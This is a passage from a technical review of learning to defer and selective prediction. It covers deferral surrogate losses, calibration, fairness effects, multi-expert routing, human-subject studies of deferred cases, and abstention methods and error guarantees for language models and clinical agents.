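The loss now has to cover every input, whoever answers it. Write m for the expert's answer, and let g(x) = 1 mean, as before, that the system releases the classifier's answer f(x). The system loss is

L(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x) + ℓ(m, y) · (1 − g(x))]

This is the fixed-penalty goal from the first section, with the expert's loss in place of the constant penalty d. Madras and colleagues prove that the two goals are equivalent when the expert's loss is the same on every input, so learning to abstain with a fixed penalty is a special case of learning to defer.

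The best rule follows from comparing the two options on a single input. Let q_k(x) be the true probability of class k, and e(x) the probability that the expert is right. The classifier's best answer is wrong with probability 1 − max q_k(x), and the expert is wrong with probability 1 − e(x). The system should therefore

defer when e(x) ≥ max q_k(x)

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) states this rule and proves it optimal when all errors count equally. The rule can defer a case that a fixed threshold would keep, or keep one that the threshold would defer, as the next table shows for a threshold of 0.7.

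| Case | Classifier's chance of being right | Expert's chance of being right | Threshold of 0.7 | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | releases (80%) | defers (95%) |
| B | 55% | 50% | defers (50%) | releases (55%) |

If the two cases are equally common, the threshold gives an accuracy of 65% and the optimal rule gives 75%. A threshold above 0.8 would defer both cases and raise accuracy to 72.5%. No threshold can reach 75%, because the classifier is less confident about case B than case A, so any threshold that defers A also defers B.

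A penalty for consulting the expert raises the threshold for deferring. If an error adds 1 to the loss and a consultation adds 0.2, the system should defer only when the expert is at least 20 percentage points more likely than the classifier to be right. It would then keep case A.

When the expert has information that the classifier lacks, e(x) is an average over all the cases that look the same to the classifier. A doctor who can order another test might be right on 95% of these cases, even though no model could be right on more than 80% from the image alone.

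Madras and colleagues tested the idea on two real datasets, one on reoffending by criminal defendants (COMPAS) and one on patients' health, with simulated decision-makers who had extra information. In one test, they flipped the decision-maker's predictions 30% of the time for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still beat both the model and the decision-maker, because they deferred more often on older defendants and less often on younger ones. A model trained with a fixed penalty for rejecting could not learn this difference.

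### Deferral as an extra class

The system loss counts errors, so training needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag construct one by treating deferral as an extra class. For a task with K classes, the network has K + 1 outputs, and a softmax turns them into probabilities p_1 to p_K for the classes and p_defer for deferral. The loss on one example is

−log p_y − [m = y] · log p_defer

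where [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right on this example and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which rewards the correct class. The second rewards deferral, but only on examples where the expert was right.

To see what this loss teaches the network, average it over everything that could happen at one input x:

−Σ q_k · log p_k − e · log p_defer

The class probabilities q_k add up to 1, so the weights in this expression add up to 1 + e. A sum of this kind is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight:

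p_k = q_k / (1 + e) and p_defer = e / (1 + e)

All the outputs share the same denominator, so p_defer is largest exactly when e is at least as large as every q_k. Picking the largest output therefore gives the optimal rule. In case A, the ideal outputs are 0.41 and 0.10 for the two classes and 0.49 for deferring, so the system defers. In case B, they are 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, so it predicts.

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it exactly, over all possible functions, yields the best decisions for the original loss. Consistency is a minimal requirement. When Mozannar and Sontag trained a system on CIFAR-10 with an inconsistent loss, adapted from Madras and colleagues to handle more than two classes, it learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the classifier always looked like the better choice.

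But consistency assumes that the network can represent any function, which real networks can't do. A second property, realizable consistency, applies to a limited family of models. If some model in the family makes no errors when combined with the expert, minimising the surrogate should find such a model. According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), the 2020 surrogate lacks this property. For the setting with several experts, they construct losses that have it, and prove that one of these losses is also consistent in the ordinary sense.

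### Estimating the expert's accuracy

The deferral output contains an estimate of how often the expert is right. Solving p_defer = e / (1 + e) for e gives

e = p_defer / (1 − p_defer)

A p_defer of 0.4 gives an estimate of 0.67, but a p_defer of 0.6 gives 1.5, which can't be a probability. This never happens at the minimum of the loss, where p_defer is at most 0.5 even with a perfect expert. However, a softmax output can take any value between 0 and 1, and nothing in the network stops this one from exceeding 0.5.

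In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that the problem is common in practice. They simulated an expert on CIFAR-10 who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated probability that the expert was right was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Capping these values at 1 made them valid probabilities but left them overconfident, with an average gap of 7.58 percentage points between estimated and actual accuracy.

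An invalid estimate can still lead to the right decision, because the system only has to pick the largest output. Validity matters when someone uses the estimate itself, for example to tell a hospital how much risk remains after a referral, or to add a consultation fee after training.

Verma and Nalisnick solve this by giving each output its own sigmoid, so that each handles a separate yes-or-no question. One output estimates whether the label is "cat", another whether it is "dog", and the last whether the expert is right. This "one-vs-all" loss is also consistent, and its estimate of the expert's accuracy always lies between 0 and 1. It reduced the average gap on CIFAR-10 to 3.01 points. On a dataset of 10,015 skin-lesion images, with a simulated expert who was right 74% of the time, the distance between the predicted and true distributions of expert error fell from 26.7 to 8.0. Accuracy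 was about as good as with the softmax loss, or better. The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to sum to 1.

### Training together or in stages

As with SelectiveNet, joint training can help only when the model or the data are limited. Mozannar and Sontag showed the benefit on an artificial task with data from two groups, where the expert followed the best possible rule for one group. The classifier and the deferral rule were both limited to linear boundaries. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fit neither well, while one trained with the expert can be fitted mainly to the group that the expert handles badly.

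Whether it does so depends on α, the weight on the ordinary loss for examples the expert gets right. Setting α = 1 gives the loss above, while at α = 0 the classifier isn't trained to label those examples. Over 200 random versions of the task, the system with α = 0 was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one that trained the classifier and a model of the expert separately and then compared their confidence. With α at 0.5 or 1, joint training had no advantage. Verma and Nalisnick note that the loss is consistent only when α is 1, so the best-performing version here lacked that theoretical guarantee. When the model is simple, training the classifier to fit every label leaves it little capacity to specialise.

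Joint training also makes better use of scarce data. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes perfectly, the joint system was 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for the separately trained one. With the full training set, the advantage was only 1 percentage point, averaged across a range of experts.

Many engineers already have a trained classifier and can't afford to retrain it, so they leave it unchanged and train only a router. The router treats the classifier as one more expert with its own error rate and running cost. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, calls this two-stage setting crucial in practice. If a new doctor joins or a cheaper model becomes available, only the router needs more training. The classifier can't specialise, but the experiments suggest that this is a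 small loss when the classifier is large and has plenty of data.

### When few examples have expert labels

Both approaches require a record of how the expert did on the training examples, and few organisations can pay a specialist to label a whole dataset. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to avoid this using CIFAR10H, which contains about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They simulated an average annotator by drawing one of these labels at random for each image. This annotator was right on 95.2% of all images, 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses.

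They treated half of these images as the only ones with expert labels and kept the other half for testing. The surrogate loss depends only on whether the expert is right, so they trained a model to predict this from the 5,000 labelled images and used its predictions for the 50,000 ordinary training images, which had no expert labels. The table compares this method's results with those of two others, averaged over ten random splits.

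| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier's accuracy on the cases it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in missing expert labels, then train jointly | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Train on the 50,000 images, then learn to defer on the 5,000 | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Separate models, compare confidence | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The best system made errors on 3.7% of images, compared with 4.8% for the annotator alone, and needed the annotator for just under half of the images. The separate models did no better than the annotator alone, though they used much less of the annotator's time.

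These figures also imply that the annotator was right on about 93% of the images that the best system deferred, compared with 95.2% overall, so the deferred images were harder for people too. An estimate based on the annotator's average accuracy would therefore overstate the benefit of deferring them.

### A fair expert in an unfair system

Mozannar and Sontag also tested deferral on 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Classifiers for this task often flag harmless tweets in African-American English. The researchers measured this disparity as the difference in false positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The classifier alone had a disparity of 0.226, and a simulated expert, who was 90% accurate on both groups, had a disparity of 0.03. When the system deferred by comparing the classifier's confidence with the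 expert's, its disparity was 0.449, about twice that of the classifier alone.

Even a fair expert can widen the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose there are 100 harmless tweets in each group, and the classifier wrongly flags 50 in group A and 27 in group B. It is confident about most of its mistakes in group A and unsure about those in group B, so the system defers 10 of the mistakes in group A and all 27 in group B. The expert corrects 90% of the deferred mistakes in each group, which leaves 41 wrongly flagged tweets in group A and about 3 in group B. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 23 percentage points to about 38. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern for abstention, where confident mistakes on one group also remain under a stricter threshold.

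The combined system can also have a larger disparity than the expert alone. A different simulated expert, who made more mistakes on the tweets not in African-American English, had a disparity of 0.084, and the combined system had one of 0.151. Testing the classifier and the expert separately is therefore not enough to predict how fair the combined system will be. Training with Mozannar and Sontag's loss did not give a significantly lower disparity than the confidence rule.

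Madras and colleagues add a penalty to the system loss when error rates differ between groups. When the decision-maker was heavily biased, the resulting model deferred at different rates for the two groups to offset the bias. The penalty requires a group label for each training example, as does the remedy for abstention.

### Several experts

With several experts, the optimal rule compares the classifier with the expert most likely to be right on the input. The obvious extension of the surrogate gives each expert its own extra class and rewards every expert who is right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach performs worse as the number of experts grows.

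Part of the problem is the shared denominator, which becomes 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. If the classifier has a 95% chance of being right and one expert has 90%, the ideal outputs are 0.50 and 0.47. Adding seven copies of the same expert doesn't change the best decision, but it lowers the outputs to 0.116 and 0.110, so a small training error can reverse their order.

The extra rewards also distort training. If six of eight experts are right on an image, that image gets seven times its usual weight. Such images tend to be easy, so training gives the most weight to images where the choice of who answers hardly matters. An earlier remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the correct expert with the highest current score, but training then lowers the scores of all the other correct experts. A specialist who is right on a few rare cases can lose out to a generalist who happened to start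 with a slightly higher score.

Montreuil and colleagues instead separate the class outputs from the expert outputs, in what they call a decoupled surrogate. The classes share a softmax because exactly one of them is correct. Each expert has its own sigmoid because any number of experts can be right at once. One expert's result therefore doesn't directly affect the training of the class outputs or the other experts' outputs. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR10H and Covertype, a dataset of forest types, this was the only method they compared that improved on the classifier alone every time. It also remained stable as they added experts.

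The system can also choose what information an expert receives. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system pick an expert and, optionally, an extra source of advice such as retrieved documents. Advice can change which expert is best, but using it adds to the loss. For example, an error might add 1 and a blood test 0.04.

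| Doctor | Error rate without test | Error rate with test | Cost without test | Cost with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Second | 12% | 11% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Ordinary deferral would choose the second doctor, but the cheapest option is the first doctor with the test.

One way to learn such choices is to multiply a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, but this can favour the wrong choice even with unlimited data. In one of the paper's examples, the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. The product loss favours the second expert because it includes the first expert's high cost with advice, even though the system would never use that advice.

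The paper's alternative estimates each option's error rate when a reference expert is right and when that expert is wrong, then averages the two, weighted by how often each case occurs. If an option has an error rate of 10% when the expert is right and 60% when the expert is wrong, and the expert is wrong 20% of the time, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The reference expert works without advice, so its result is available for every training record, including those where nobody paid for the extra source.

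### Limited expert time

If the expert can take only a fixed number of cases, the system should defer those with the largest gain, e(x) − max q_k(x). For example, the classifier might have an 80% chance of being right on one case and the expert 95%, while on another case the figures are 55% and 60%. If the expert has time for only one, the system should defer the first, because that gains 15 percentage points instead of 5. A system that defers its least confident cases first would defer the second.

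In practice, cases arrive one at a time and may have to wait. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, describe a system in which a language model's uncertain answers join a queue for expert review. Each deferral uses expert time and makes later cases wait longer. The system defers when the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the combined loss from review and delay, so the confidence required to answer without review depends on the length of the queue.

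As a simplified example, suppose a wrong answer adds 10 to the total loss, a review adds 1, and each waiting case adds 0.1 per round. The expert has a 50% chance of finishing a case in each round. If no more cases arrive, adding one to an empty queue increases the loss from waiting by 0.2, and adding one to a queue of nine increases it by 2. Including the review, deferring adds 1.2 to the loss when the queue is empty and 3 when nine cases are waiting. The system should therefore release answers that are at least 88% likely to be right when the queue is empty, and at least 70% likely when nine cases are waiting. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would go to the expert if the queue were empty, but to the user if nine cases were waiting.

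The system also has to learn how reliable the model's answers are, but it gets the correct answer only after an expert reviews a deferred case. If it overestimates the model's accuracy at some confidence level, it stops deferring those cases and gets no data to correct the estimate. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, so it defers more cases until enough reviews have come back. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made a difference when experts were slow, but not when they cleared each case before the next arrived. The analysis assumes that experts are always right. If they make mistakes, a deferral prevents fewer errors, so the same rule would defer too often.

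Experts' availability and reliability can also change over time, as when they go off shift or get tired. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for both changes and assumes that the system is told only whether the answer it chose was right. Its algorithm sometimes picks an option at random to keep its information current. Under certain assumptions, the algorithm's average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed linear rule in hindsight.

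### How people respond to a deferred case

Two experiments with real participants suggest that people answer deferred cases differently than they would have without the system. All the experts described so far were simulations, recorded labels or assumptions, and using them takes for granted that deferral does not change a person's answers.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The system deferred about 1% of images, which would cut the human work from about 300 hours a month to 3 at most. They showed 80 deferred images to 198 people recruited online. Each person saw some images with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and some with both.

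People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged across images with and without the message.

Showing people the predictions lowered their accuracy overall, even though the researchers had chosen the images so that exactly half the predictions were right. Showing a correct prediction by itself raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while showing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. People already tended to agree with the model on the images it got right, so correct predictions could fix fewer mistakes. The images the model got wrong were hard for people too, and people followed the prediction more often when they were unsure.

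Breast screening is an obvious use for deferral. In Germany, two radiologists read each set of images independently, and most of the hundreds of images they interpret every week show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a system that assesses the clear cases automatically and refers the uncertain ones to a radiologist. They evaluated it on past cases, so the study can't show whether radiologists read an exam differently when they know an algorithm referred it.

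Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this kind of reaction with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The cases described real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. About half of the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For the others, the system withheld some predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

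The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. The table gives the results for the conditions with these predictions.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
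| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The overall difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. For this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't. The predictions the model did show may also have drawn their attention away from the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, although the experienced group also included more physicians and the study wasn't designed to compare the two groups.

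The study was an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients. The table also leaves out any benefit from the correct predictions that the system did show. On the other hand, no real system could identify the model's mistakes this well, since Jabbour and colleagues had the true diagnoses.

The message helped in the wildlife study and may have hurt in the clinical one. Each wildlife image raised a single question, while the clinicians had three questions about each patient and could see the model's answers to some of them, which made a missing answer look like information. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

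In the optimal rule, e(x) has to be the expert's accuracy on deferred cases when shown the message that the system will display. If a classifier is 58% likely to be right on some group of cases, and doctors working alone are right on 62% of them, the rule defers. But if the doctors' accuracy drops to 55% when they read that the model has deferred, the system would be more accurate if it answered itself. An engineer can check for this by testing the system with the people who will use it and measuring their accuracy on the cases it defers to them.

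### What the system delegates

A system that defers hands over both the input and the responsibility for answering it. Madras and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a fixed black box, and Mozannar and Sontag's loss represents the expert only by whether she was right. When a system defers to a doctor, the deferral rule does not control which diagnoses she considers or the order in which she rules them out. The wording of the message and the choice of advice can affect her answer, but she still decides how to interpret them.

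The rule does not affect the classifier's answers after training either. Raising the consultation fee moves some cases from the expert to the classifier, but it does not change the classifier's answer to any of them.

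## Withholding answers from a language model

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so its softmax response can compare the chosen class with every alternative. A language model writes free text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nobody can list all the alternatives. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that free text is also ambiguous, because different sentences can mean the same thing. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "It's Canberra" and 0.15 to "The capital is Canberra". Together, these answers give Canberra a probability of 0.95, but no single wording has a probability above 0.5.

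### Judging whether an answer is correct

The variety of wordings also makes errors harder to count. The cheapest method, exact matching, accepts an answer only if it matches one on a list of known correct answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reviewed 150 graded responses, using a language model to propose labels and a person to check them. The review found 40 correct answers that exact matching had counted as errors. It confirmed all 64 that exact matching had accepted. (The sample was stratified, so these counts don't give the error rate for the whole test.)

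Many researchers instead use a second language model as the judge. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their judge, gpt-oss-20b, with human labels on 300 outputs and found 91% agreement. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, the judge did not credit a correct answer, and in only one did it accept an output that wasn't correct. Such a judge makes a system look slightly worse than it is. Four newer models agreed with the human labels a little more often, but each accepted between 8 and 21 outputs that weren't correct. Those errors are more worrying when an engineer has to keep the error rate below a limit.

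### Scores for generated text

The simplest score is the probability that the model gave to its own answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. This penalises long answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while three tokens with 0.8 each have a product of 0.51. Averaging the logarithms removes the effect of length:

s = (1/n) · Σ log p(tokenₜ | question and earlier tokens)

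The ten-token answer ranks higher by this measure. If the model reasons before it answers, Zhang and colleagues average over only the tokens of the final answer. The score still depends on wording, so an unusually worded true statement can rank below a familiar false one.

Another score, P(True), comes from giving the model the question and its proposed answer in a new prompt and asking whether the answer is true. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

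A third approach measures agreement among samples. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model answers the same question ten more times with some randomness. The system puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then computes the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

Here p_c is the share of samples in group c. If all ten samples agree, the entropy H is 0. If they split seven, two and one, it is 0.80. The score is −H, so more agreement means a higher score. The extra samples affect only the score, and the system still releases its original answer or nothing. Sampling ten more answers takes a lot of compute, and the score can't detect a consistent mistake, because an answer gets the best possible score even when all ten samples contain the same error.

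A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal representation at the end of the answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It takes less computation to run but needs labelled examples. For image captions, Sarkar and colleagues use a separate model that measures how well a caption fits an image. They found the raw measure unreliable because typical values differ from one subject to another. Their method improves it by looking up captions of similar images and checking how well near-miss captions fit.

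### Why models guess

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

which is more than the 0 for abstaining. Under this rule, even the wildest guess is worth making.

Terven and colleagues use a rule that removes this incentive. The user sets a confidence threshold τ. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention earns 0. An answer that is right with probability p therefore has an expected score of p − τ. With τ at 0.85, the same guess, with p = 0.1, has an expected score of −0.75. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 − τ for abstaining.

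The same incentive arises in reinforcement learning, where training makes a model's highly rewarded answers more likely. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewards that depend only on correctness don't penalise guessing and often increase the rate of wrong answers in other subject areas. The paper proposes Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), in which the model states its confidence with each answer and is penalised for the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

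Describing the penalty in the prompt isn't enough to stop the guessing. Terven and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, a confidence threshold of 0.65 or 0.85 and let it reply "IDK". Averaged over the two thresholds, it answered 79% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and 43% of those answers were wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to 34% of all questions and abstained on 21%.

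### Selective answering or abstention training

An engineer can deal with these wrong answers in two ways. In selective answering, the model always writes an answer, and the system releases or withholds it based on a separate score. In abstention training, the model itself learns to write "I don't know".

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with selective answering, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of factual questions. A model trained to abstain has a fixed coverage, so they set the threshold for selective answering to match that coverage and then compared selective risk.

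The strongest evidence for abstention training comes from TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method. Its standard form gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Its selective risk averaged 26.9% over the nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with 31.3% when the same starting model answered selectively using semantic entropy.

To find the source of this advantage, Zhang and colleagues separated the errors that a system withholds from those that training corrects. Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the system gives 70 answers and withholds 30. If 24 of the withheld answers were wrong, 16 errors remain among the 70 it gives, a selective risk of 22.9%. If training also corrects five more of those 70 answers than it makes wrong, 11 errors remain and the risk is 15.7%.

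The starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. For selective answering, the figure was 59.5% with average token probability, 74.8% with P(True) and 84.6% with semantic entropy. Selective answering with semantic entropy was therefore as accurate as TruthRL in choosing what to withhold. TruthRL had the lower risk because its training had also improved the answers. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that SelectiveNet's benefit came from a better classifier.

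Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the same starting models for accuracy alone and applied a separate score afterwards, a method they call TAPS. The training reward gives no credit for abstaining, which encourages guessing, but the score can be used to withhold those guesses later. The table shows average selective risk. It also includes R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say whether it is sure, and UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Each row has its own coverage, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

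| Abstention method | Its own risk | Starting model with semantic entropy | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

TAPS with a probe has the lowest average risk in every row, but its lead over TruthRL is small. Over three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the lead averaged 1.5 points, and TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons. All of the lead came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower on average. With Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure facts, TruthRL's risk was 27.9%, compared with 30.8% for TAPS. These gaps are smaller than the judge's error rate, so it is safest to treat the two methods as about equally accurate.

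Accuracy training can also make the model's own confidence less informative. For Llama, the scores based on token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training.

TAPS and TruthRL differ more clearly in how they control coverage. Moving one threshold changes coverage in TAPS, whereas TruthRL has to be retrained with a different reward for abstaining, r. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is 2p − 1, so the model should abstain when p is below (1 + r)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore give cut-offs of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of the nine settings, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across these rewards. In the ninth, coverage fell from 45.5% to 38.2% as the reward for abstaining fell, when it should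 have risen.

Part of the explanation may be that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Terven and colleagues point out that if none of the responses is an abstention, a larger penalty for answering lowers all the rewards equally and so has no effect on training. For example, raising τ from 0.6 to 0.9 changes the rewards for right and wrong answers from 0.4 and −0.6 to 0.1 and −0.9, but the difference between them is still 1.

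Adding a score and a threshold to a TruthRL model sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on two of the three datasets. But the threshold can only reduce coverage, because the system has no answer to release when the model has written "I don't know".

Terven and colleagues ran their own comparison in October 2026 with Qwen3-14B. For selective answering, they kept the answering model fixed and trained a selector, an adapted copy of the model, on 8,000 of the model's answers labelled right or wrong. Separately, they trained the answering model itself to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning. The table shows the selector, the reinforcement learning version that did best on TriviaQA, and a P(True) score adjusted on labelled data, all averaged over the same two confidence thresholds. None of the methods had trained on NQ-Open, the second dataset.

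| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector and P(True) chose from the same answers, and the selector released more of them with fewer errors. The reinforcement learning results are weaker evidence because each run used only 504 questions, while Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 or 10,000 in their experiments.

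The selector did badly on NQ-Open. With τ at 0.65, releasing answers is worthwhile only if fewer than 35% of them are wrong, but 45.7% were. With τ at 0.85, the limit was 15%, but 33.8% were wrong. A system that never answered would have scored higher in both cases. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than P(True) did, so the main problem was that its probabilities, which had been adjusted on TriviaQA, were too high for NQ-Open questions.

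### Training on the risk-coverage curve

Training can also target the ranking directly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* introduces Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), which bases its reward on AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. The model writes an answer and a confidence figure. At each training step, RLSR pools 1,536 answers, 32 for each of 48 questions, and ranks them by stated confidence. In a pool of n answers, the one ranked r-th from the bottom has the weight

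w = 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1)

A right answer earns its weight w, and a wrong one loses w. In a pool of four, the weights from lowest to highest confidence are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so a mistake at the highest confidence loses about eight times as much as one at the lowest.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On questions of the same kind, RLSR had an AURC of 0.44, compared with 0.51 for RLCR and 0.56 for training on correctness alone. On six other datasets, the figures were 0.41, 0.46 and 0.47. The model's AURC on those datasets was 0.44 before this training, so only RLSR improved it.

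RLSR changes both the answers and the score, because the same network produces both and right answers earn more reward. Most of its advantage over the other two methods comes from the score, since all three had similar error rates at full coverage. On questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for RLCR. However, RLSR's confidence figures were less accurate as probabilities than RLCR's.

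In a test on medical exam questions, the target was at least 75% accuracy on the released answers. RLSR reached 78.9%, but at only 3% coverage, or about 38 of the 1,273 questions. RLCR released about 18 answers and narrowly missed the target. These samples are too small to show that either method would reliably meet it.

SelectLLM, introduced in *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction*, brings selective prediction into fine-tuning and optimises the model's performance on the questions it covers, which is close to SelectiveNet's goal. SelectLLM improved the balance between coverage and performance on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and a set of medical-concept questions. Fine-tuning can change the answers as well as the selection score, so a better balance doesn't by itself show which of them improved.

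### What COIN guarantees

None of these training methods guarantees an error rate. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) sets the threshold using the same binomial bound as SGR. It generates one answer per question for a set of questions with known answers, then chooses the most lenient threshold whose error bound is within the user's limit.

As with SGR, the guarantee limits the average error rate among released answers, with a probability that the user chooses (95% in the experiments). It holds only if new questions come from the same distribution, and it also depends on the judge. For open-ended questions, COIN's default judge counts an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer is above 0.7, so a sentence with one wrong date might pass. If 3% of released answers pass the judge but are false, a 5% limit allows up to 8% real errors.

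Wang and colleagues argue that COIN needs no correction for trying many thresholds, because it requires every stricter threshold to pass as well. This works if the engineer tests thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure. But the strictest thresholds release too few answers to pass: with a 5% error limit, a threshold needs at least 59 answers even if all of them are correct. The engineer therefore has to choose a more lenient starting point in advance. Taking the most lenient threshold that passes, as the paper's practical instructions suggest, would still require a correction.

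In experiments, COIN released many more correct answers than an earlier method, conformal alignment. With a 15% error limit on CommonsenseQA, it released 85% of the correct answers, 36 percentage points more. The average test error was below the limit, but individual tests could exceed it. In one comparison, a version of COIN with a looser bound scored 92% and the standard version 79%. A looser bound can't release more answers, so the difference must come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted a test as zero if its error rate exceeded the limit, which must have happened to the standard version in at least 13% of the tests. This doesn't disprove the guarantee, because the guarantee applies to the true error rate and the measured rate also varies by chance.

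### Agents that escalate cases

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested selective release on AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Sixteen agents each audited 750 clinical cases, for example by checking a patient's record for kidney injury after a scan, and returned a verdict with a stated confidence for each case. The system accepted the verdict if the confidence reached a threshold and otherwise sent the case to a human reviewer, a form of deferral.

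Without review, the agents gave the wrong verdict on 24% to 34% of the cases used to set the thresholds. They could answer "indeterminate" when the record lacked data or was medically ambiguous, which was the right verdict for about a fifth of all cases. Stated confidence often helped little. The Gemini models, for example, gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases.

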